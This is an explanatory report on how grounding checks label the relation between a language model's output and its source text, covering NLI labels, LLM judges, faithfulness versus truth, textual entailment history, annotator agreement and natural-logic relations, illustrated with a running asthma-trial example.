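# Graded entailment relations for checking whether model outputs are grounded in a source text

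## What a grounding check compares

A grounding check tests whether a language model's output is supported by the text it was supposed to draw on. This source text may be an article the model summarised, or documents a search engine fetched before the model answered a question. The check compares a statement from the output with the source and labels how the two relate. The simplest label is yes or no. Many checks use more labels because a statement can fail in different ways: the source may contradict it, support only part of it, or cover the same subject without confirming or contradicting it.

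The *source* is the text against which one checks an output, written D in formulas. A *claim*, written s, is a statement from the output that can be true or false. Take as the source this short report of an asthma trial:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults with mild asthma at a hospital in Leeds. Over twelve weeks, patients on the drug had 18% fewer attacks than patients on placebo. The authors say the drug may also help people with severe asthma.

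A model that had read it might write any of these:

| | Claim | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial enrolled 240 adults with mild asthma. | The same fact in the same words |
| 2 | More than 200 people took part. | Follows by arithmetic |
| 3 | The trial took place in England. | Follows once the reader adds that Leeds is in England |
| 4 | The drug helps people with severe asthma. | Stronger than the source, where the authors say only that it may |
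| 5 | The trial enrolled 240 adults and was funded by the drug's maker. | First half supported, nothing about the second |
| 6 | The drug is sold as a tablet. | On the subject, but absent |
| 7 | Patients on the drug had more attacks than patients on placebo. | Contradicted |
| 8 | Attacks were 18% less frequent on the drug than on placebo. | A paraphrase |

Few readers would disagree about how to label claims 1, 2, 7 and 8. Claims 3 to 6 are harder, and two reasonable checks can label them differently.

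### From an output to a verdict

Most checks on long outputs split the output into claims, find the source passages relevant to each claim, label each pair of claim and passage, and combine the labels.

The first step is decomposition, which splits a sentence into separate claims. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a good claim is the right size for the labelling model and can be verified as true or false. The original sentence must entail it, so that splitting adds nothing new, and it must make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. Claim 5 has not been decomposed. A splitter would turn it into "The trial enrolled 240 adults" and "The drug's maker funded the trial", and each would get its own label.

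A three-sentence source needs no search, but for longer sources, the pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) splits candidate pages into chunks and keeps the five most relevant to the claim. If the search misses the only passage that supports a claim, the labelling step will report that the source doesn't address it, and the mistake will look like the writer's.

A grounding check combines results across passages, where one good match is enough, and across claims, where every claim matters. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) built both ideas into a score for summaries. It finds the source sentence most likely to entail each summary sentence, then averages the entailment scores over the summary. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents a stricter system, RT4CHART, for retrieval-augmented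 generation (RAG), which means answering a question from retrieved documents. RT4CHART cuts the documents into overlapping chunks, looks in each for evidence for or against the claim, and merges the results into a provisional label. Because some claims need evidence from two chunks at once, it then checks the claim again against the full text, using the provisional label only as a hint. A single unfaithful claim is enough to flag the whole answer. An output with seven sound claims and claim 7 would fail that test, while an average would give it a fairly high score.

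### Who assigns the label

The third step is the heart of the matter, and two kinds of model perform it.

The older kind is a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the task as picking the relation between the meanings of two sentences from a small set, typically entailment, neutral and contradiction. NLI papers call the first sentence the premise or text and the second the hypothesis; in a grounding check these are the source and the claim. The classifier gives each label a probability. It learns the labels only from its training pairs, which are short. Premises average about 14 words in the dataset released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), and about 22 words in the later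 one by Williams and colleagues. A source of several pages is far longer than the premises in either dataset.

The newer kind is a judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The prompt defines the labels, so changing the scheme takes a few minutes and no training, but small differences in wording can strongly affect the verdicts. *FaithLens* (2025) uses three labels (Attributable, Not Attributable, Contradictory) and accepts a claim that the document strongly implies but doesn't state. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses two labels, requires direct support or trivial entailment, and has the judge answer "not faithful" when in doubt. Claim 3, about England, could plausibly pass under the first prompt and fail under the second.

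Some researchers keep the standard NLI labels for this reason. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) gave their judges the ordinary three-way instructions, reasoning that judges react strongly to complex or unfamiliar ones. They tested 13 models on deliberately easy pairs, for which at least 80 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same label. The smallest model matched the human choice 59% of the time, and the best matched it 94% of the time.

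### Faithfulness is not truth

A grounding check measures faithfulness, which is whether the source supports the output. An output can be faithful without being factually correct (true of the world), and vice versa.

If the Leeds trial really enrolled 204 adults and the report contains a misprint, Claim 1 is faithful but false. Claim 6 is unfaithful even if it is true that the drug comes as a tablet, because no one could learn that from this source.

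*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency checks, defines faithfulness strictly, as depending only on the source and not on real-world facts. This is partly for a practical reason. People's judgments of whether a statement is true in general depend on what they know and believe, but they can at least consult the same source. Under this definition, a grounding check cannot catch errors in the source.

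The two failures often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. The summary is also false, so the example does not separate the two failures. The term "correctness" can cause confusion too. In *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question-answering agents for businesses, it means that a response contains the answer on the benchmark's scoring sheet. An agent that responds that it lacks the evidence for an answerable question counts there as faithful but incorrect, although it has asserted nothing false.

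### Two questions, four answers

The basic labels fall out of two yes-or-no questions. Write D ⊨ s for "D entails s", meaning that if everything in D is true then s is true too, and ¬s for the denial of s. (How strict "if D then s" should be is the subject of the next section.) Ask whether D ⊨ s, and then whether D ⊨ ¬s:

| D ⊨ s? | D ⊨ ¬s? | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Entailment | Claim 2 |
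| no | yes | Contradiction | Claim 7 |
| no | no | Neither (absence; "neutral" in NLI) | Claim 6 |
| yes | yes | Both: the source is inconsistent | Claim 1, if another sentence gave the enrolment as 204 |

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) defined the four labels of their dataset this way in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, but with formal provability in place of ⊨. They call the fourth label "paradox" and say that most NLI datasets leave it out because it is uncommon in real texts. It is more likely to come up in a check on retrieved documents, since two documents can easily disagree.

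In classical logic an inconsistent source entails every sentence, so one misprinted enrolment figure that made the source contradict itself would put all eight claims in the fourth row, including the one about the tablet. Checks used in practice avoid this problem because they compare a claim only with the passages relevant to it. A three-label scheme has no separate label for conflicting evidence, so a conflict may be labelled neutral. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) therefore distinguishes an annotator who finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction from one who finds strong reasons for both.

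Under the table's scheme, asthma claims 1, 2 and 8 are entailments and claim 7 is a contradiction. The other four belong in the third row, at least if the checker uses no outside knowledge of geography. For example, the source entails neither that the trial took place in England nor that it did not, and neither that the drug helps in severe asthma nor that it fails to. The two questions therefore put a half-supported claim in the same category as a wholly invented one.

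Separating them also requires checking whether the source entails part of the claim, whether it entails a weaker version, and whether it would entail the claim if some facts from elsewhere were added. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) includes the last check in its definitions by using a second symbol, E, for world knowledge. A sentence that does not contradict D is "fabricated" only if D and E together do not entail it. If E includes the location of Leeds, claim 3 is not fabricated.

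### What a yes-no check throws away

A yes-no check tests only whether D ⊨ s. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, objected that this does not distinguish claims the text contradicts from claims it merely fails to entail. In her test set of 800 pairs, the two-way answer key marked 390 as not entailed. Only 72 of those were contradictions, so treating every "no" as a contradiction would have been wrong about four times in five.

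A strict yes-no check rejects claims 4, 5, 6 and 7 alike, but each needs a different repair. Claim 4 needs the word "may", claim 5 needs its second half cut, and claim 7 needs "more" changed to "fewer". Claim 6 has to be removed unless somebody can find another source for it.

Summarization researchers have names for two of these faults. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) call a fact an intrinsic error if the source contradicts it and an extrinsic error if the source is neutral on it. If a news item reports an earthquake in northern Italy, a summary that places it in central Italy makes an intrinsic error, and one that adds seven deaths makes an extrinsic error. They observe that the automatic metrics of the time did not distinguish between the two.

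Falke and colleagues point out that neutral content is unwelcome in a summary because everything in a summary should follow from the document. *TRUE* merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single "inconsistent" label, partly because most existing datasets had no finer labels and partly because a filter needs only a yes or a no. Another option is to collect the finer labels first and merge them afterwards. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and the last three all count as not supported. Collecting finer labels first seems preferable where the budget allows it, because a stored "no" doesn't show which of them applied.

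Entailment, contradiction and neutral are categories that can be counted, but they do not form a scale because their definitions do not rank them. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ranked, but the distances between them are not defined. Voorhees concedes in a footnote that averaging such ratings is questionable, if convenient, because the average assumes equal steps. A numerical score treats the gap between 0.2 and 0.4 as equal to the gap between 0.6 and 0.8.

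Ranking the relations by how much the source supports the claim, from contradiction up through absence and partial support to entailment, works for some claims but not others. Claim 5 fits this order, but a claim that the trial enrolled 240 adults and found that patients had more attacks on the drug does not, because the source supports the first half and contradicts the second. Whether that claim ranks above or below the harmless claim about the tablet depends on what the reader stands to lose.

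Classifier probabilities are easy to misread in a similar way. An entailment probability of 0.6 expresses the classifier's confidence in the label, not how much of the claim the source supports.

### From textual entailment to retrieved documents

These labels predate the models they are now used to check. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini introduced the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), published by the European research network PASCAL. They wanted one shared task that would capture the inferences needed in question answering, summarisation, translation and other work. Systems had to mark each pair of a text and a hypothesis True or False. A hypothesis counted as False if any part of it could not be inferred from the text, so Claim 5 would have been False. Half the pairs were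 True, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and most of the systems scored between 50% and 60%.

The third challenge introduced three labels in an optional pilot, in which systems answered YES, NO or UNKNOWN (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). The pilot aimed to push systems towards more precise distinctions, according to the organisers' page, Stanford NLP Group's *RTE3 pilot*. The task proved hard. Voorhees found that, across 12 entries, systems recognised half of the entailments and 12% of the contradictions. The fourth challenge still adopted the three-way task, and the fifth kept it alongside the two-way task (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*).

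Eight hundred test pairs were too few to train a neural network, so Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 by showing photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams and colleagues later collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. This method produces the three labels in equal numbers, but there is no reason to expect the same balance in real model outputs.

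Large datasets produced good classifiers, which researchers tried on summaries with mixed results at first. Falke and colleagues used classifiers to pick the best of five candidate summaries. In one sample, the summarisation system's own first choice was wrong 42% of the time, and the strongest classifier cut that to 28%. A weaker classifier helped slightly on the sample but raised errors from 26% to 29% on new articles. Results were better three years later, when *TRUE* tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. Large NLI models were among the strongest, along with methods that generate questions from the output and answer them from the source. Systems such as RT4CHART now make the same kind of comparison between answers and the retrieved documents they were written from.

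### Measuring agreement and error

To say how good a check is, one compares its labels with a person's, and first one person's with another's. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Agreement between two annotators can be measured by κ = (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of items on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In the first entailment challenge, two annotators agreed on about 80% of a set split evenly between True and False. They would have agreed on 50% by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which the organisers called moderate agreement.

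The same 80% agreement means much less when annotators label most claims as grounded. If both annotators call 90% of claims grounded, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. This split is closer to the usual case than an even one, because most claims in a competent model's output are grounded.

Which errors count as false positives depends on what the check is meant to detect. This report follows *TRUE* in treating the check as a detector of inconsistent text. A false positive is therefore a supported claim that the check flags, as when it rejects claim 8 over its wording. A false negative is an unsupported claim that the check passes. Claim 7 is a likely example, because nearly all its words occur in the source. In a real case from Falke and colleagues, an article was about a house, built for a former Australian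 prime minister, that had opened for inspection the day after his death. One summary described the house as "built for inspection", and all five classifiers put the probability of entailment at 96% or more.

The false positive rate is the share of supported claims that the check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it passes. In the entailment challenges, "positive" meant a pair where entailment holds, so the two terms swap meanings in papers that follow that usage.

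## When a source entails a claim

The formula D ⊨ s does not specify how strict the "if D, then s" has to be. Logicians use a very strict standard. The organisers of the entailment challenges used what an ordinary reader would conclude, and later schemes for annotating model outputs fall somewhere in between. In the asthma example, claims 1, 2 and 8 state that the trial enrolled 240 adults with mild asthma, that more than 200 people took part, and that attacks were 18% less frequent on the drug than on placebo. These claims make good tests because almost everyone accepts them.

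### Logical entailment

In logic, a source D entails a claim s if D cannot be true while s is false. The source entails Claim 1 because the claim only leaves out the hospital in Leeds, and enrolling 240 adults at a hospital necessarily means enrolling 240 adults.

Claims 2 and 8 are less clearly entailed. For claim 2, 240 is more than 200 and every adult is a person, but the source gives the number who enrolled, while the claim is about the number who took part. If 50 people withdrew before the first dose, a strict reader could accept the source and reject the claim. Claim 8 changes a count ("fewer attacks") into a rate ("less frequent" attacks). The two comparisons agree if the groups were the same size, or if the 18% already compares attacks per patient. They differ if 150 people got the drug, 90 got the placebo, and the 18% compares total attacks.

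Strict entailment is hard to use in practice because ordinary sentences seldom rule out every odd possibility, even those that hardly any reader would raise. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) mention a system that translated sentences into formal logic and searched for proofs. It found a proof for fewer than 4% of the pairs in the first entailment challenge, although half of all the pairs were true entailments.

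Logical entailment is also too permissive in some cases. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical review of the competing definitions, that every text entails any statement that cannot be false. The asthma report therefore entails that the drug's maker either did or did not pay for the trial. Requiring the deduction to use the text excludes such statements, but not claims that are hard to derive. A set of axioms entails all its theorems, including those whose proofs would be a major intellectual achievement. Similarly, a table of raw patient data entails the result of any calculation on it, even one that would take a statistician a week. A reader could not confirm such a claim just by reading the source.

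### What a typical reader would infer

The entailment challenges defined entailment by readers' judgments. According to *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". NIST's guidelines for entrants, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), add that the definition assumes a common understanding of language as well as background knowledge.

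Claims 1, 2 and 8 easily pass this test. So does claim 3, since typical readers know that Leeds is in England. Korman and colleagues count a matching step, from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", as textual entailment.

Taken literally, the definition counts some conclusions that do not come from what the text means. A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something," and a person who reads "All your base are belong to us" can infer that its author is not a native speaker of English. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to infer H from the proposition that T expresses. They also ask what a typical reader would be justified in inferring, rather than what that reader would infer, so a common mistake no longer counts as entailment. If most people took "18% fewer attacks" to mean that 18% of patients stopped having attacks,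 the asthma report still would not entail that claim.

Even with these repairs, the definition is still loose for a grounding check. If the participants were 240 adults with mild asthma, it is all but certain that some were women, and a reader would be justified in believing so, but the source doesn't mention the participants' sex. Almost all the support comes from what the reader already knew about adults.

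Adding a sentence to a source never cancels a logical entailment, but Korman and colleagues show that it can cancel a textual one. The asthma report textually entails claim 2, but it would not if it also said that 50 people withdrew before the first dose. A check that compares a claim with one retrieved passage can therefore pass a claim that the rest of the document undercuts. This is another reason to look again at the full text, as RT4CHART does.

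Chaining textual entailments is unsafe because A may entail B, and B may entail C, without A entailing C. Each step only has to be likely, so uncertainty accumulates. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of holding, there is about a 35% chance that all ten hold.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) presents a test designed for model outputs, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm "According to P, s".

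"According to the report, more than 200 people took part" sounds right, as do the versions with claims 1 and 8, but "According to the report, some of the participants were women" sounds wrong, no matter how likely it is that some were. Adding "according to the report" makes the sentence about what is in the source, whether or not the claim is true, so this test fits faithfulness better than the challenge definition does.

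Some sentences depend on context that must be filled in before anyone can apply the test. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and annotators judge that fuller sentence. Rashkin and colleagues call it an explicature, a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and makes sense without the conversation. They also fix the time at which the claim is evaluated, because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be false at one time and true later.

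In their study, annotators first read the output without the source and marked whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported all of the output. The researchers hid the source first because annotators who can see it tend to forgive unclear writing. Annotators had to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys and fail any output with misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

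As expected, models scored higher when they received the relevant document. On 200 conversational questions, 87% and 88% of the understandable answers from two fine-tuned models with the document passed, compared with 22% and 25% for versions without it. Pairs of annotators gave the same AIS verdict 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79.

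The generic hearer is an idealisation, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge, since real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Two of the researchers re-annotated 50 examples from each of two datasets and tended to be harsher than the hired annotators. For example, the annotators passed an answer describing a charity that John Mayer founded, but the researchers did not, because the matching sentence in the document gave the founder only as "mayer". In another hard case, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions. Claim 2 needs arithmetic but no knowledge of films, so it is a much safer inference.

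### Seven relations and three labels

All these definitions concern whether the claim follows from the source, but two sentences can be related in other ways. MacCartney and Manning use seven relations. For each relation, the table gives a word pair from their paper and a claim that would have that relation to a source consisting only of the sentence "The trial enrolled more than 200 adults".

| Relation of source to claim | When it holds | Word pair | Claim | NLI label |
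|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both true or both false | couch, sofa | It enrolled over 200 adults. | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | The claim is true whenever the source is, but not the reverse | crow, bird | It enrolled more than 100 adults. | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | The source is true whenever the claim is, but not the reverse | European, French | It enrolled more than 300 adults. | Neutral |
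| Negation | Exactly one is true | human, nonhuman | It enrolled 200 adults or fewer. | Contradiction |
| Alternation | Never both true, possibly both false | cat, dog | It enrolled fewer than 100 adults. | Contradiction |
| Cover | At least one is true, possibly both | animal, nonhuman | It enrolled fewer than 300 adults. | Neutral |
| Independence | Any combination is possible | hungry, hippo | It took place in Leeds. | Neutral |

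The seven relations come from treating meanings as sets. The meaning of "crow" is the set of all crows, and the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Any two sets x and y divide the universe into four regions: things in both, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or occupied, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In nine of them, x or y is empty or contains the whole universe, as happens with self-contradictions and tautologies. MacCartney and Manning set those aside as rare in everyday speech, which leaves seven. For independence, where all four regions are occupied, *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014) uses "turtle" and "pet", a clearer pair than the hungry hippo. Some turtles are pets, some are not, and many pets are not turtles.

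The three NLI labels depend on only two of the four regions, the ones where the source is true. This is reasonable for a check that takes its source as given. The label is entailment if the "source true, claim false" region is empty, contradiction if the "both true" region is empty, and neutral if neither is empty.

This is why reverse entailment is labelled neutral. If the source reports a trial with more than 200 adults and the claim is that it had more than 300, the claim entails the source. Grounding requires the source to entail the claim, and this source does not, because the trial could have had 250 adults. *MonaLog* (2019), an inference system that uses the same set relations, also treats a narrower expression as entailing a broader one, and the broader one as neutral towards the narrower. Claims slightly stronger than their source, a frequent kind of error, therefore get the label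 "neutral".

The relations also let one follow an inference step by step. MacCartney and Manning's system turns the source sentence into the claim through a series of small edits, gives each edit a relation, and then joins the relations into one. Deleting a modifier normally yields forward entailment, as "red car" entails "car". Claim 1 requires only deleting the hospital in Leeds. Claim 2 also requires deleting the asthma, widening "adults" to "people" and "240" to "more than 200", and replacing "enrolled" with "took part". Each of these edits yields forward entailment or, loosely, equivalence, and together they yield forward entailment. Claim 8 requires deleting the twelve weeks and replacing "fewer" with "less frequent", which also yields forward entailment.

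A source does not always entail a claim made by leaving out some of its words. For example, an alleged spy may not be a spy. The word "no" also reverses the direction of entailment, so "No adults with severe asthma took part" does not entail "No adults took part", although every word of the claim occurs in the source. MacCartney and Manning's system handles such reversals, and it reached 70% accuracy on FraCaS, a standard suite of inference problems. It is weak on long chains because joining unknown or mixed relations loses information. In their simulations, a chain of randomly chosen relations became completely uninformative after five joins on average.

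### Explicit and implied support

Forward entailment covers both a near-copy of the source and a conclusion that takes some working out. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* separates them in the labels of its summarisation dataset, VeriGray:

- A claim s is *explicitly supported* if D ⊨ s and, for each event, relation or state in s, D contains a semantically equivalent one.
- A claim s is *implicitly supported* if D ⊨ s and s is not explicitly supported.

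Claims 1 and 8 are explicitly supported. Claim 2 is only implicitly supported, because the source gives the enrolment as 240 and has no phrase equivalent to "more than 200". In one of the dataset's examples, an article about Eugene winning the right to host the 2021 world athletics championships adds that Osaka's 2007 championships were "also awarded without a bidding process". A summary sentence says that this was not the first time, which follows from the article even though the article contains no such phrase.

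In these definitions, D includes knowledge of the language, such as the fact that adults are people. Facts about the world, such as the location of Leeds, belong to E, and a claim that needs them gets a different label. The prompt for judges adds that an implicitly supported claim may be weaker or less certain than the document, but never stronger. In natural logic terms, this rule allows forward entailment but not reverse entailment.

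Separating explicitly supported sentences from the rest is meant to save human effort. The explicitly supported ones are easy to judge, so a checker could accept them automatically and send the others to a person. In tests on VeriGray, the share of hallucinated sentences among those accepted fell steadily as the threshold rose towards explicit support. When GPT-5 judged the sentences using retrieved web pages, that share fell below 4% while GPT-5 still accepted more than 60% of sentences.

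*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implied entailments. An explicit entailment follows from word meaning and grammar, while an implied one takes a further mental step, which may involve logical reasoning, world knowledge, conversational convention or figurative language. For example, suppose Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party tonight, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." The explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be tired, and the implied entailment is that she would prefer not to go.

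The dataset draws on 10,000 examples of indirect answers and social norms from four existing collections. Google's Gemini-Pro model turned each example into a premise with an implied entailment, then altered that entailment to produce an explicit entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction, giving 40,000 hypotheses in total. The six authors checked 200 pairs, with three of them labelling each pair. Agreement between them had a kappa of 0.711, and the majority agreed with the dataset's label 93.5% of the time.

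Older NLI datasets contain few implied entailments. A classifier trained to tell implied from explicit entailments found 9% implied in the caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues and 4% in the ten-genre dataset of Williams and colleagues. Models trained on those two datasets recognised 94% and 97% of the explicit entailments in the new data, but only 50% and 53% of the implied ones. A grounding check built on such a model will tend to reject inferences that people accept. Training on the new data raised accuracy on implied entailments to 88.5%. Six general-purpose models of mid-2024, each prompted with eight examples, scored 61% to 74%, and five of the six did worse on implied entailments than on the dataset as a whole. Havaldar and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to formal prose such as medical text, and that readers from different cultures may disagree about what a remark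 implies.

The bigger difficulty for grounding is that the label "implied entailment" covers both inferences that must hold and inferences that might not. Claim 2 and Sophie's reluctance both get this label, but claim 2 follows by arithmetic, while Sophie could be tired and still go to the party.

In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also use "implied", but for an even weaker relation. They check whether each step in a model's explanation rests on the question or on earlier steps. Their judge labels a step "entailment" if the earlier steps establish it, and "implied" if they make it plausible or natural but leave a gap that something else would have to fill. The researchers rank the labels from contradiction through neutral and implied to entailment. They discard any implied link whose nearest premise is three or more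 steps back, because such links often reflect little more than a shared topic.

Applied to the asthma report, the three sets of definitions give roughly these labels:

| Claim | *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* | Havaldar and colleagues | Kohli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | Explicitly supported | Explicit entailment | Entailment |
| 2: More than 200 people took part | Implicitly supported | Implied entailment | Entailment |
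| 3: The trial took place in England | Neither, as it needs world knowledge | Implied entailment | Implied |
| The authors plan a trial in severe asthma | Neither | Neutral | Implied |

A percentage of "implied" claims therefore means little without the definition used to produce it. Kohli and colleagues did get better results with their method on 305 reasoning steps from 40 real urology cases. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards both accepting sound steps and flagging problematic ones. Four models that judged the steps directly scored between 0.08 and 0.37, mostly because they accepted nearly every step. The same four scored between 0.55 and 0.58 when they only labelled links and an algorithm traced each step back to the case description. On mathematical proofs, two of the models improved and two got slightly worse. The gains came from using the labels, the distance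 filter and the tracing together, so they are weak evidence for the "implied" label by itself.

### Implicature and presupposition

Writers often convey something without asserting it, which linguists call implicature. Korman and colleagues give the example "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived". Readers conclude that some passengers died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have written "all". The sentence textually entails that some passengers died but does not logically entail it, since it would still be true if everyone had survived.

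In the asthma report, the authors say that the drug *may* help people with severe asthma, and readers will gather that the authors do not yet know whether it does. Suppose a model writes, "The authors do not know whether the drug helps in severe asthma." Annotators applying the "according to" test could reasonably disagree about this sentence, because their instructions forbid assumptions beyond what the text conveys, and an implicature is something that a text conveys without stating. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* counts pragmatic knowledge as part of the document, which seems to allow implicatures, and Havaldar and colleagues deliberately include them. It would be safer to label implicatures separately from strict consequences, because a writer can take an implicature back without contradiction, as in "Most of the passengers survived; in fact, all of them did."

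A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. "Patients on the drug had 18% fewer attacks than patients on placebo" presupposes that some patients were on placebo, so if a model given this source writes "Some patients received a placebo", its claim is grounded.

A presupposition causes problems when it is in the claim. Suppose a source reported that every patient on the drug had fewer attacks, and a model wrote that the patient from Scotland who took the drug had fewer attacks. If there was such a patient, the claim must be true. Semanticists call this Strawson entailment, which means that the claim follows if its presuppositions are true. A grounding check should not assume that they are, because the model may have invented the Scottish patient.

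Failed presuppositions also make it harder to tell neutral claims from contradictions. For example, a source D may report that there was only one trial, while the claim s is that the second trial enrolled children. Some philosophers would call s false, which makes it a contradiction. Others would call it neither true nor false, in which case D entails neither s nor ¬s, and s is classed as neutral although it plainly conflicts with the source.

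A check can miss unsupported content in questions. "Why did the drug fail in severe asthma?" asserts nothing, but it presupposes a failure that the asthma report does not contain. AIS applies only to declarative sentences, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the presuppositions of questions to future work. A pipeline that splits outputs into claims will miss this presupposition unless the splitter writes it out as a separate claim.

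### Labelling how a source supports a claim

Most fine-grained schemes subdivide errors and leave "supported" as a single category. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes subdividing the supported claims, so that readers can see which ones to check more closely. Its candidate labels include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and deduction that depends on extra assumptions.

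Four commercial systems were asked for the second-quarter revenue of a fictional company, Acme, whose report said "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One system repeated the figure, another quoted the phrase around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue in the quarter was US$847.2 million, which answers the question most directly but only follows from the report if "revenue" means "total revenue". A yes-no check would pass all four. Answering "Is Acme doing well?" requires a further judgment about what counts as doing well.

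Their other example uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A system asked what the cat sat on can quote "a mat" or paraphrase the sentence. The claim that the cat is able to sit is a deduction. They classify the claim that an animal sat on the mat as a deduction that depends on the assumption that cats are animals.

The asthma claims fit these labels fairly well. Claim 1 is close to a quotation, claim 8 is a paraphrase, claim 2 is a deduction, and claim 3 is a deduction that assumes Leeds is in England. An induction would be "The drug reduces attacks in adults with mild asthma", which generalises from 240 patients to everyone like them. Many readers would accept that sentence as a summary of the trial, and if it were labelled a generalisation rather than "supported", they could see that it goes beyond the patients studied.

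So far this is an untested proposal for a taxonomy. Sarkar and colleagues plan to collect candidate relations from linguistics and the theory of argument and keep those that annotators can tell apart and readers can use. They would then measure agreement among annotators and build a benchmark for models.

Sarkar and colleagues worry most that the categories will multiply, because almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated premise. In their cat example, they count "cats are animals" as an extra assumption. MacCartney and Manning treat the same kind of step, from crow to bird, as part of what the words mean, and under the definitions in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* it would require nothing beyond the document. Even the supposedly plain deduction that the cat is able to sit assumes that whatever does a thing is able to do it. Annotators would need a rule for which premises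 to count before they could apply the labels consistently.

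## Contradiction and absence

A source that does not entail a claim either rules the claim out (contradiction) or leaves it open (absence). The asthma report clearly rules out claim 7, that patients on the drug had more attacks than patients on placebo. It clearly leaves open claim 6, that the drug is sold as a tablet. For many other claims, the choice between contradiction and absence depends on how strictly one reads "rules out" and on whether the claim and the source are about the same event.

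### Strict and loose contradiction

Under the strict definition, D contradicts s if D ⊨ ¬s, so no possible situation makes both true. Unlike entailment, contradiction is symmetric, so if the source rules out the claim, the claim also rules out the source. Claim 7 meets this standard because one group of patients cannot have had both fewer and more attacks than another over the same twelve weeks.

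Suppose a model writes that the trial took place in Glasgow, but according to the source, the patients enrolled at a hospital in Leeds. Both could be true if the patients enrolled in one city and received the drug in another, though hardly any reader would think of that. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning, uses a looser definition, which Chan and colleagues adopt: two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". This definition is the counterpart of the "most likely true" standard for entailment, and it makes the Glasgow claim a contradiction. Contradictions are still fairly rare in the data from the entailment challenges, making up about 10% of the pairs in Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora*, which relabelled those datasets with three labels.

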